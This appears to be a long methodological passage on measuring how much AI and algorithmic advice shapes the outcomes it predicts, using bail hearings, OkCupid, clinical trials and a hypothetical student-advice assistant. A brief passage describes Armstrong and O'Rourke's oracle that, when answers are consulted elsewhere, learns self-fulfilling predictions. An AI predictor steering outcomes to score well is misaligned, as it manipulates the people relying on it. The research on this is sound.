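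*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a later version of HeartSteps in which algorithms adjust the chance of some suggestions to each participant. This can make the app more useful, but it makes a simple comparison between cases with and without a suggestion misleading. Suppose 500 wavering students would match an assistant's advice half the time and 500 settled students would match it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they see it. If the assistant shows its advice to 80 per cent of the wavering students and 20 per cent of the settled ones, the match rate is 58 per cent among those who see it and 82 per cent among those who don't. Advice that had no effect appears to lower the match rate by 24 points. Researchers can correct this by recording each student's chance of seeing the advice, then weighting each case by one divided by the chance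 of the assignment that student got. Both match rates are then 70 per cent.

### Recommendations to a judge

A courtroom trial came closer to the full design by generating a recommendation for every case and withholding a random half of them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula used an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. Rules then turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return.

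Court staff calculated the scores for every case and gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't time a case to get a printout. The researchers recorded each arrested person's missed hearings and new charges. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision agreed with the recommendation. The table gives the paper's counts, with percentages calculated from them.

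| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with "signature bond" | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Judge agreed with "cash bail" | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Match rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds granted | 705 | 705 |

Showing the judge the printout raised the match rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Shuffling the sealed recommendations would produce a match rate of about 57 per cent. So around 13 points of agreement beyond chance would have occurred without the printout, and 5.6 points came from the judge seeing it. An evaluator who looked only at the cases with printouts would have credited the tool with all the agreement beyond chance. The formula was not designed to predict the judge's decisions, and the 13 points probably arose because both the formula and the judge took criminal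 history into account.

Imai and colleagues concluded from the same trial that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The table shows that both findings can be true because the judge became more likely to follow the recommendation in both directions, so the changes cancelled out and the number of signature bonds stayed the same. Comparing only how often people choose each option can therefore miss influence that comparing match rates reveals.

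Whether the advice helped is harder to establish, because nobody knows how someone who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that random assignment still allows a fair comparison. The share of arrested people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Some of these people get signature bonds and behave well, which is recorded, and the rest get cash bail needlessly. So if the group with printouts has two more well-behaved people on signature bonds per 100 cases, it must have two fewer needless cash bail decisions, even though the total remains unknown. The opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, can be seen in the records.

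On this measure, the printout did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions, and following them automatically would have led to more needless bail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, similarly finds that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions.

Their method assumes that the advice affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge mentioned the score in court. The student assistant violates this assumption because a discouraging message may demoralize even students who stay. The university can still compare average credits or grades between the advised and withheld groups, but it cannot attribute the whole difference to better or worse decisions about staying.

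### What breaks the design

Students in the withheld group may get advice elsewhere. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 students, 40 per cent of the withheld group get the same recommendation from another chatbot and respond to it as the advised group does. The withheld group's match rate rises from 55 to 65 per cent, so the assistant's foresight appears to be 15 points instead of 5, and its influence 15 points instead of 25.

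Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about the same problem in training, and say that nobody should put an erased question to a second oracle. If investors always do this, and the second oracle predicts a profit of 6 for the company in the example, the profit will be 7.8 whenever the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle then learns to predict 7.8, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 8.88. Holtman notes that the version with imagined erasures has the same weakness if the people in the system's model consult another oracle when they see a blank screen.

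A university that runs several assistants can make one random draw per student and apply the result to every assistant. It cannot stop students from using outside chatbots, but it can ask both groups after the deadline whether they did. If 40 per cent of the students from whom advice was withheld got the same advice elsewhere, dividing the measured influence of 15 points by the remaining 60 per cent gives the true figure of 25, provided that the advice would have affected the students who found it elsewhere as much as the others. The uncorrected figure is more useful to a university deciding whether to buy this particular assistant, because it measures what the assistant adds when students can already ask others.

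Withholding a recommendation can also change students' behaviour if they know it exists, because they may assume it was bad news. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults* describes a trial that avoided this by telling all participants that they might get a message after responding to a prompt. Some never would, but participants didn't know which group they were in. The university could tell all students that some replies include a recommendation and others contain only general information. Students who know the assistant well may still notice that something is missing, so the university should ask them afterwards which group they thought they were in.

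Advice also spreads between users. A student who reads "drop" may persuade a flatmate to leave the same course, or leave a place on another course for someone else. If the assistant tends to give flatmates the same recommendation, students in the withheld group will match their unseen recommendations more often, which hides some of the influence. If it gives flatmates different recommendations, the match rate can fall instead. The usual remedy is to randomize whole halls of residence or course sections, so that most conversations are between students in the same group. This requires more students, because people who live or study together tend to resemble one another.

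Experts can also carry advice from one case to another. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply what they learned to patients in the holdout set. The judge in Dane County saw the printout in about half of the cases and could have done the same. If so, the 5.6 points would understate the tool's influence. Assigning some doctors only to holdout patients and the others only to patients with scores would prevent this, as long as what doctors learn in one period doesn't stay with them in the next. If it does, the team suggests treating it as another change in medical practice that the next version of the score has to reflect.

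Withholding advice at random doesn't remove the influence of earlier advice to the same person. Suppose the assistant convinced a student last year that they were bad at mathematics. This year it predicts that the student will drop statistics, the university seals the prediction so that the student doesn't see it, and the student drops the course. This counts as foresight in the trial, although the assistant helped create the belief that made the prediction correct. A micro-randomised trial has the same limitation, because it measures the effect of one more prompt on someone who has already received many.

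To measure the assistant's total influence, the university needs a group of new students whose advice it records but withholds from their first question until the end of the study. For the other students, it could randomly choose whether to show each later recommendation. Comparing match rates for shown and withheld recommendations in this second group would measure the effect of a single recommendation, and comparing the second group with the group that never received advice would show how much influence had built up. If withholding advice for that long is unacceptable, the university could leave a gap between rounds of advice so that earlier effects have time to fade, although students' beliefs about their own ability may outlast any practical gap.

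The remaining objection is ethical, because the university would be denying students something useful on a coin toss. This objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the advice helps. In Dane County, for example, the trial found no sign that withholding the printout made the judge's decisions worse. The objection is stronger once there is good evidence of a benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that even then, giving everyone a score can be worse, because a score that nobody can update properly becomes inaccurate for the whole population. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score would be intolerable. They consider withholding easier to justify for problems such as tooth decay, where ordinary practice often works well and mistakes are rarely serious.

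The university can reduce the harm to students by withholding only a small share of the advice, offering students who don't get it an appointment with a human adviser, and stopping the trial early if they do clearly worse. The appointments would change what the trial measures, because it would then compare the assistant with a human adviser. Before the draw, the university should identify students who must get an answer, such as one who would lose a visa by dropping a course, and leave them out of both groups. If staff wait until after the draw, then show the advice to the students they worry about most and remove them from the withheld group, the students left in that group will no longer be comparable with those who saw their advice.

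## Changing the content of advice at random

Some predictions are hard to withhold because other software depends on them, and nobody has decided what that software should do without them. A tester can instead keep sending predictions but change their content at random. If outcomes follow the random changes, the predictions are influencing the outcomes, because a random change contains no information about the future.

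### Adding noise to predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). They describe a classifier that estimates whether a search result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features results with high scores, more people click on them and their scores rise further.

The people who built the score may not know that it affects the evidence it is based on. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives the example of a team that scores searches for commercial intent, using the price of clicks on advertisements as evidence. A second team hears about the score and starts fetching more advertisements for high-scoring searches. Advertisers then compete harder, clicks cost more, and the next round of scores goes up. The first team could stop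 this loop by switching off the second team's rule, but only if it knew the rule existed.

A correlation between this week's scores and next week's would prove nothing, since a commercial search usually stays commercial. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number, ν, to each score before publishing it. Nothing else in the world depends on ν, so if the next scores move with it, publication must be the cause. In the simplest version, the feedback is linear:

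next prediction = prediction without feedback + β × (original prediction + ν).

Here β is the amount by which the next prediction rises when the published one is a unit higher. The estimate of β is the slope of a straight line fitted to the next predictions against the noise:

estimated β = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

The same arithmetic works when the outcome replaces the next prediction. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, one company makes a profit of 6 if no prediction is published, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the prediction if one is. Suppose a forecaster who believes the profit will be 6 tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 7 or 5. The profit is 8.4 if the forecaster publishes 7 and 7.2 if the forecaster publishes 5. A difference of 2 in the noise produces a difference of 1.2 in the profit, so β is 1.2 divided by 2, or 0.6.

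The slope cannot be used to estimate what would happen if the forecaster published nothing, because adding noise only compares one published prediction with another. Extending the line back to a published prediction of zero gives a profit of 4.2, but the company makes 6 when nobody reads a prediction. Wager and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers how feedback changes with the published score but not its overall level, so they set its average to zero by convention. Sealing a prediction allows a comparison with publishing nothing.

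Precision depends on how large the artificial noise is relative to the natural variation in the next prediction. With *n* independent cases,

variance of the estimate ≈ natural variance / (*n* × variance of ν).

Suppose the student assistant shows each student an estimated chance of staying, after adding a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If about half the students stay, the outcome has a standard deviation of 50 points. With 1,000 students, the standard error of β is 50/(5 × √1,000), or about 0.32. Even if each extra point shown raised the chance of staying by half a point, the university could not confidently distinguish that from no effect. With 100,000 students, the standard error would be about 0.03. Doubling the size of the random error improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of students.

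A tester can also reduce the natural variation by subtracting from the next prediction the part that could be forecast from today's. If today's scores explain 96 per cent of the variance in next week's, this cuts the standard error to a fifth, which has the same effect as collecting 25 times as much data. The gain is smaller for students, whose choices are much harder to predict than a search engine's next score.

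Larger noise makes the published predictions worse, so the tester has to balance their accuracy against the stability of later corrections. Chamandy and colleagues simulated 52 weekly rounds of 100,000 predictions, using the estimated feedback to correct each new round. Of the three noise levels, a standard deviation of 0.7 worked best. At 0.1, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. Noise of 1.3 spoiled the early predictions and added little stability later.

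Wager and colleagues' pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, which engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The researchers took about 100,000 records from log files, used half to fit the classifier, and planted artificial feedback in the other half. About half a dozen rules raised certain features of an item after it received a high score. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale, the method recovered the shape of the planted feedback fairly well. This was a demanding test of the statistics because the rules deliberately broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published score. The study did not measure live feedback, so it could not show whether the search engine's real scores were influencing themselves.

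### Giving students each other's advice

A recommendation to stay in a course or drop it has no decimal places to change, so the equivalent experiment gives some students advice written for someone else. Suppose the assistant recommends staying to 500 students and dropping to another 500. The university records these recommendations, pairs each student in the first group with one in the second, and tosses a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, both students read their own advice, and if tails, they read each other's. At the end of term, the university counts how many students completed the course.

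| Assistant's own recommendation | Student reads "stay" | Student reads "drop" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 80% complete | 30% complete | 50 points |
| Drop | 70% complete | 20% complete | 50 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points | |

Reading "stay" instead of "drop" raises completion by 50 percentage points, whichever the assistant would have recommended. Among students who read the same recommendation, completion is 10 points higher for those the assistant would have told to stay than for those it would have told to drop. That 10-point difference reflects the assistant's judgement, because both groups read the same advice.

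Students match the advice they read 80 per cent of the time when it is their own, and 70 per cent of the time when it is the opposite advice, meant for another person. An evaluator who saw only the 80 per cent could not tell that an assistant that got every recommendation backwards would have nearly the same record. If the university instead took the substitute advice from a random student, half of the swaps would leave the recommendation unchanged, and the match rate would be 75 per cent.

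These figures agree with the earlier example, in which sealed advice matched 55 per cent of choices. Because half of the recommendations are "stay", a 10-point difference in completion adds 5 points to the match rate and a 50-point difference adds 25. The choices of students who read their own advice match it at a rate of 50 + 25 + 5, or 80 per cent. For students who read the opposite advice, the rate is 50 + 25 − 5, or 70 per cent, because the message they read contradicts the assistant's judgement.

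The evaluator should not test foresight by comparing the swapped students' choices with the recommendations they never saw. Only 30 per cent would match, because these students read arguments for the opposite choice. The assistant's judgement would then look far worse than guessing, when it is slightly better.

The 5 points equal the assistant's foresight only if the same 10-point difference would appear among students who read no advice. Forceful advice might outweigh the circumstances that the assistant had judged correctly. The difference would then be larger without advice, and the swapped trial would underestimate foresight. The trial also doesn't show which recommendation affects students' decisions. Without advice, 80 and 70 per cent of the two groups might have completed the course, which would mean that "drop" lowered completion and "stay" had no effect. Or the figures might have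 been 30 and 20 per cent, which would mean that only "stay" had an effect. A third group whose advice is kept sealed would settle both questions, if the university can withhold advice from at least a few students.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a random comparison for a related problem, in which people use advice to decide what to try. Suppose a funder asks an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, then funds that project. If it succeeds, the oracle may have chosen well, or the funding may have caused the success. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose also funding another project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice performs. If 60 per cent of recommended projects succeed and 50 per cent of random ones do, only the 10-point difference reflects the oracle's judgement, because both groups received grants.

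This comparison requires both projects to be treated equally after the draw. A team that knows the oracle chose it may work with more confidence or attract better staff. A judge who knows may mark it kindly, especially since Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the judgement of success to be entirely subjective. The funder could hide from teams and judges which project came from the oracle. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) uses the counterfactual oracle instead. When nobody sees the oracle's answer, the funder picks both teams at random, funds them for a year and compares them, so no team can benefit from an endorsement. Neither version requires giving anyone false advice, but the funder may give a grant to a worse project.

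### Experiments with false information

The dating site OkCupid ran an experiment much like the swapped-advice trial. It calculates a "match percentage" for each pair of users from their answers to questions on subjects such as religion and films. The percentage predicted how long conversations lasted and whether people exchanged contact details, but the site's co-founder Christian Rudder worried that "maybe it works just because we tell people it does". *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) explains that the site told some pairs with a true score of 30 per cent that they were a 90 per cent match, and told some good matches that they were bad ones. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) reports that pairs with true scores of 30, 60 and 90 per cent saw one of those three numbers at random, so the displayed score was wrong two-thirds of the time.

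The outcome was whether a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages. Malysz's *OKCupid* (2016) gives the figures for bad matches. Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) gives the figure for good matches that the site described as bad, and Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* gives the one for good matches that users knew to be good.

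| True match | Site displays 30% | Site displays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% have a conversation | 17% have a conversation |
| 90% | 16% have a conversation | 20% have a conversation |

Rudder concluded that the "myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", which fairly describes the 17 and 16 per cent, but the true score still mattered. On average across the table, displaying the higher number added 5.5 points and actually being a better match added 4.5. The true score made a difference of 6 points when the site displayed 30 per cent and only 3 when it displayed 90 per cent, as would happen if strong encouragement obscured some of the real differences between pairs.

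The percentages also leave out part of the influence, because they cover only pairs in which someone sent a first message. Malysz reports that among true 30 per cent matches, the chance of a first message rose from 14.2 to 16.9 per cent when the site displayed the higher number. Multiplying the chances at the two stages gives 1.4 conversations per 100 pairs with the true score and 2.9 with the false one, so across all pairs the false score doubled the number of conversations.

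Rudder's post gives no sample sizes, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 16 and 17 per cent, or between 3 and 6 points, is due to chance. Four messages are also a weak sign that two people like each other. One reader of the post described going on dull dates, and sending polite messages afterwards, because a score above 90 per cent made it seem that things would improve. The experiment is good evidence that a displayed score makes people more willing to try, but it provides little evidence about whether they end up liking each other.

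Suggestion can affect people's bodies as well as their choices. Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested people's genes and then told them at random that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene related to obesity. In one experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill, and those told they had the high-risk version had less endurance. In the other, 107 people ate a meal, and those told they had the protective version felt fuller afterwards. Measurements of breathing and of the body's response to food shifted in the same directions.

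Because the researchers knew everyone's real genes, they could compare the effect of the assigned result with the difference associated with the actual gene. The effect of the assigned result was sometimes larger. Single common gene variants usually have small effects, however, so even a modest effect of suggestion could exceed them. If a genetic test seemed to predict endurance in people who knew their results, much of its apparent accuracy could still come from telling them those results.

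These effects may not last. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, a 2016 systematic review, pooled six studies of physical activity with 1,704 participants. Giving people real genetic risk estimates had no detectable effect on activity (standardised difference −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.07). In *Effect of Knowledge of Personal Metabolic-Trait SNP Genotypes with Tailored Lifestyle Recommendations*, a 2026 trial with 53 overweight or obese young adults, learning real results made no significant difference to weight after 6 or 18 months.

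However, Turnwald and colleagues compared bad news with good news, whereas most of the later comparisons were between people who got a genetic result and people who did not. If bad news discourages some people and good news encourages others, the average effect of getting a result can be zero even though its content matters. There is a hint of this in the 2026 trial, where participants with a genetic risk of obesity gained weight over 18 months if they learned their results, while those in the control group lost some. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and with so few participants it could easily be chance.

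The third experiment tested how false information and quality affect people's choices over time. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an online music market in which 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. Participants saw how popular each song was with earlier visitors. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and tracked what later visitors downloaded.

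For most songs the false ranking came true, because songs that only seemed popular attracted real downloads. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking never fully replaced the real one. The false information also weakened the link between how appealing a song was and how popular it became, and it reduced the total number of downloads. These results are less certain than the large number of participants suggests, because each visitor responded to earlier visitors and the experiment contained only a few separate markets. Salganik and Watts call the results "partial and speculative".

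Van de Rijt explains in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but some choose the best option even when it is less popular. Their choices raise its count, which gives later people more reason to choose it, until it becomes the most popular. The student assistant lacks this safeguard unless students can see how earlier students fared after taking or ignoring its advice.

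### Consent and credibility

OkCupid's users did not know about the experiment while it was running. Mangalindan (2014) reports in *OKCupid* that Rudder published the results a few weeks after news that Facebook had changed the mix of positive and negative posts shown to over 600,000 people without their explicit consent. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder defended the test by saying that the site later gave the correct score to everyone who had sent a message under a false one. That doesn't help people who never wrote to a good match because the site had described it as a bad one. A reader of Rudder's post also distinguished comparing two versions of a page, which websites do constantly, from lying to users about a result.

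Turnwald and colleagues took more care. According to Stanford News (2018), they chose genes related to obesity and exercise because results about cancer would have been more distressing. Participants held a possibly false belief for one hour, under supervision, before the researchers explained the study and offered them their real results.

A false recommendation to drop a course is harder to correct. In the swapped-advice example, about 250 students whom the assistant would have told to stay are told to drop instead, and 175 of them leave. Among the same number who read the assistant's real advice to stay, only 50 leave. The experiment therefore causes about 125 students to leave, and explaining the swap after the deadline doesn't give them their places back. It also causes about 125 others to finish a course that the assistant would have told them to drop.

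The university could limit swapping to students for whom the assistant considers the two choices almost equally good, and tell everyone in advance that chance may decide such recommendations. The harm would then probably be small. But the trial would measure the assistant's foresight only where it is weakest, so it would provide little evidence about the students whose prospects are clearest. Advance notice would also make students trust the advice less, which would reduce its influence. A false score can influence people because earlier scores were accurate, as a reader of Wade's article suggested about OkCupid, where users had learned from experience that the score was usually right.

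Students may also notice that the advice is wrong for them. A message about three missed assignments will not persuade someone who has missed none. If students disregard swapped advice for this reason, the experiment understates the assistant's influence and overstates its foresight. Suppose a third of the students who receive swapped advice notice and act as they would have without advice, completing the course 55 per cent of the time if the assistant favoured staying and 45 per cent if it favoured dropping. The measured effect of the displayed advice then falls from 50 points to 42, and the apparent effect of the assistant's judgement rises from 10 to 18.

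One solution is to have the assistant write two messages for each student, one for staying and one for dropping, using only true facts about that student. The university records which message the assistant would have chosen, then sends one at random. This avoids obvious mistakes and outright falsehoods, but students still deserve to know that the message they receive may not be the one the assistant preferred. The two messages should be equally well argued. If the assistant argues weakly for the choice it opposes, students will tend to resist that message, and the quality of the writing will again be mistaken for good judgement.

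Adding small random errors to a displayed percentage raises fewer of these problems, since a university can honestly tell students that the number is approximate. But this method can miss the largest effects. Suppose students ignore the exact number and respond only to the recommendation, which changes from "drop" to "stay" at 50 per cent. If every student's estimate is below 35 or above 65 per cent, errors with a standard deviation of 5 points will almost never change a recommendation. The measured influence will be close to zero, even if changing the recommendation would change the completion rate by 50 points.

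Wager and colleagues allow for such jumps when they know where to look, and they combine the effects of small changes at many different scores into one overall curve. That works if the response depends only on the published score. It fails if students with estimates near 50 per cent are also the most undecided, because their large response would then be mistaken for an effect of the score itself. Someone with an estimate of 90 per cent might ignore a recommendation to drop, and adding small noise around 90 would not reveal this.

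## Comparing people who follow advice with people who do not

A university that cannot withhold or alter its assistant's advice still knows what students did after reading it. The simplest analysis compares the results of students who followed the advice with those of students who didn't. This needs no experiment, and a large gap looks like proof that the advice works.

Comparing the match rates of followers and non-followers is uninformative, because by definition followers always match their advice and non-followers never do. The comparison can be informative only about a later outcome, such as whether students complete the year's credits. Suppose 600 of 1,000 advised students follow the recommendation, and 70 per cent of them complete their credits, compared with 40 per cent of the other 400. A developer might advertise this difference as a 30-point benefit.

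The gap could be that large even if the advice had no effect. Followers may be more motivated, or have the money to cut their working hours when the assistant recommends staying and studying more. Students who trust the assistant may also trust their teachers and ask them for help. People also tend to follow advice that fits their existing plans, so someone with good reason to expect success may accept "stay" and ignore "drop". Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state more generally that comparing people by how they behaved after a treatment has no valid causal interpretation unless that behaviour was essentially random.

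### Patients who took their placebo

The best-known demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980 its researchers compared patients who took at least 80 per cent of their pills with those who took fewer. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the five-year death rates on clofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats, and on placebo.

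| | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of pills | 15.0% died | 15.1% died |
| Took fewer | 24.6% died | 28.2% died |
| All these patients | 18.2% died | 19.4% died |

The gap in mortality between patients who took their treatment as prescribed and those who did not was even larger with placebo than with clofibrate, and the two arms as a whole did not differ significantly. A reader who saw only the clofibrate column could conclude that the drug saved many lives. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start made little difference to the gaps.

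A later aspirin trial found the same pattern. Among its placebo patients, 5.1 per cent of those who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 22.0 per cent of the rest. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study that linked taking pills faithfully to fewer road and workplace accidents.

Better data can sometimes remove this kind of selection. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) reanalysed data on the 2,787 men in the placebo arm. They adjusted for 39 characteristics at entry. They also adjusted for changes recorded at visits every four months, because a man whose heart is failing may stop taking his pills and then die. In their main analysis, the gap fell from 9.6 percentage points to 0.01, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2.

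Murray and Hernán could check their method because a placebo should have almost no effect on deaths. A university doesn't know in advance what effect its assistant's advice should have, so it can't make the same check. It also rarely records what matters most, such as how determined a student was before asking.

People who follow advice may already have planned to do what it recommends, as an evaluation of TREWS illustrates. TREWS is an AI system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that confirming an alert within three hours was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the research a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, but nobody had randomised how quickly staff responded.

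Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, suspected that staff confirmed alerts quickly when they were already investigating sepsis. Using records from other hospitals, they replaced the alert with coin tosses. They assigned patients to a "followed" group mainly according to whether staff had already run a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In one set of records, 3.3 per cent of the "followed" group died, against 6.4 per cent of the others. The imaginary alerts could not have affected who died, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether the test had been run.

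TREWS's developers replied that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions about hospital staff and that adjusting for such factors did not change their result. Both teams declared commercial interests. The coin tosses show that a gap of this size can arise without any benefit, but not how much of the TREWS result arose that way.

### Dividing the 30-point gap

Comparing advised students with a group from whom advice was withheld shows how much of the gap between followers and non-followers comes from selection. Suppose 52 per cent of the students in the withheld group complete their credits. Among all 1,000 advised students the figure is 58 per cent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40), so the advice added 6 points. Comparing the whole groups as they were drawn gives the intention-to-treat effect. Joseph Bell analysed a whooping cough vaccine this way in 1941, counting every child in the group chosen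 for vaccination, including those who never got the vaccine.

The average of 6 points includes students who ignored the advice, so it probably understates what followers gained. To estimate their gain, the university has to work out how students who would have followed the advice fared without it. It cannot identify these students in the withheld group, but because the draw was random, they make up about 600 in every 1,000. If advice makes no difference to students who reject it, the other 400 succeed at the same rate in both groups. The university can therefore subtract their expected successes from the withheld group's total to estimate how many of the 600 succeeded without advice.

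| | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 600 who follow, or would have | 420 succeed (70%) | 360 succeed (60%, by subtraction) |
| 400 who don't, or wouldn't have | 160 succeed (40%) | 160 succeed (40%, by assumption) |
| All 1,000 | 580 succeed (58%) | 520 succeed (52%) |

The advice therefore raised followers' success rate by 10 points (6 divided by 0.6). The other 20 points of the gap come from selection, because followers would have done that much better than non-followers without the advice. If 58 per cent of the withheld group had completed their credits, the advised students' records would be the same, but the same subtraction would give followers a 70 per cent success rate without advice, and the whole gap would come from selection.

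For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2020), Jones, Molitor and Reif designed a health programme for a large employer and randomly decided which of nearly 5,000 employees could join. In the year before it began, the employees who later took part already had lower medical costs and healthier habits than those who didn't. Comparing participants with non-participants would have made those differences look like effects of the programme. When the researchers instead compared everyone who could join with everyone who couldn't, they found no improvement in most of the outcomes they measured.

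### Compliers and random encouragement

Some of the 600 followers would have done what the assistant recommended anyway, while others did it only because they read the advice. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) sets out the conditions for estimating the effect on the second group, known as compliers.

Because the university recorded a recommendation for every student, it can count how many in the withheld group did what their sealed recommendation advised. Suppose 40 per cent did. Reading the advice raised that share to 60 per cent, so 20 per cent of students are compliers. If the advice improved results only by changing what students did, the compliers account for all 6 points:

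effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (H1 − H0) = 6 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 30 points.

The denominator is the advice's effect on the match rate. Only 200 of the 600 followers are compliers, so an average benefit of 30 points among compliers is the same total benefit as an average of 10 points among all followers.

Sorting people by what they would do with and without the advice is an example of principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin (2002) developed as a general method. Besides compliers, the types are always-takers, who do the recommended thing either way, never-takers, who don't do it either way, and defiers, who do it only if the advice stays sealed. The coin toss cannot change a student's type, so comparing students of the same type with and without advice reveals a causal effect. "Followers" include both always-takers and compliers, so they are not a single type.

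The same calculation works when every student already has access to the assistant and the university can't withhold it. The university can randomly invite some students to try it, which researchers call an encouragement design. Suppose 50 per cent of invited students consult the assistant and 56 per cent complete their credits, while 30 per cent of the others consult it and 54 per cent complete theirs. The invitation then raised consultation by 20 percentage points and completion by 2, so consulting the assistant raised completion by 10 points (2 divided by 0.20) among the students whom the invitation persuaded.

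This design denies no one access to the assistant, but the result may not apply to students who would have used it without an invitation, and those students may rely on it most. The estimate is also imprecise when few people respond to the invitation. With 1,000 students in each group, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which becomes 11 points after the division.

The design does not measure foresight unless the university also generates sealed recommendations for students who never consult the assistant.

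### Do the assumptions hold for advice?

The university can run the draw in a way that secures random assignment and limits the spread of advice between students. The difference between H1 and H0 shows whether the advice changes what students do. The remaining two assumptions are harder to justify.

One assumption is the exclusion restriction, which Ben-Michael and colleagues also needed in Dane County. It requires that advice affect results only by changing the recorded action, so never-takers and always-takers must have the same results with or without advice. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Lecture Notes 5*, point out that random assignment does not imply this. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat a recommendation as a kind of encouragement and warn that the restriction fails when the recommendation changes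 how someone carries out a decision, such as the effort they make. A recommendation to drop may demoralise some students who stay and prompt others to hire a tutor. A student who would have stayed anyway may relax after being advised to stay.

Small effects on non-followers can change the estimated gain for followers a lot. In the 600-follower example, suppose that reading the advice unsettled students who rejected it, lowering their success rate from 45 to 40 per cent. The followers' gain would then be 13 points, not 10. If reading the advice had instead prompted non-followers to plan better, raising their success rate from 25 to 40 per cent, that would explain the entire 6-point effect, and followers would have gained nothing on average.

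In *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) found signs of this problem in a medical experiment. A clinic randomly chose which doctors would receive reminders about patients eligible for a flu vaccine. In the 1980 data, which cover 2,893 patients, 31 per cent of those whose doctors received reminders got the vaccine, compared with 19 per cent of the others. In the reminder group, 7.8 per cent were admitted to hospital for respiratory problems, compared with 9.2 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

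Admission rates were almost the same whether or not patients got the vaccine, at 8.4 and 8.5 per cent. But vaccinated patients were older and more often had chronic lung disease, which could have hidden a benefit. A student assistant could likewise look useless if the students having the most difficulty were the most likely to follow its advice.

When Hirano and colleagues assumed that reminders worked only through the vaccine, they estimated that the vaccine cut compliers' risk of hospital admission from 12.1 to 3.9 per cent. They then dropped that assumption for patients who would have got the vaccine anyway. In the new estimates, the reminder seemed to lower those patients' risk by 5.3 percentage points and the compliers' risk by only 3.7. Perhaps doctors who received reminders vaccinated earlier or gave patients other advice on avoiding flu. Both new estimates are very uncertain, but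 they cast doubt on the assumption that the whole benefit came from the vaccine.

The university could look for similar effects among students who cannot change their enrolment, such as those who ask for advice after the drop deadline. If randomly showing them the assistant's recommendation changes their grades, the advice must be affecting them through something other than the enrolment decision. Finding no effect would be reassuring, though students who still have a choice might react differently. The intention-to-treat effect stays valid even if the exclusion restriction fails, because it includes every way the advice affects results.

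The other doubtful assumption is monotonicity, which means there are no defiers, people who do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess consider defiance unlikely when recommendations are sensible, although an unconvincing argument can provoke it. Their version also excludes people who would reverse their original choice after receiving any recommendation, whichever option it favored.

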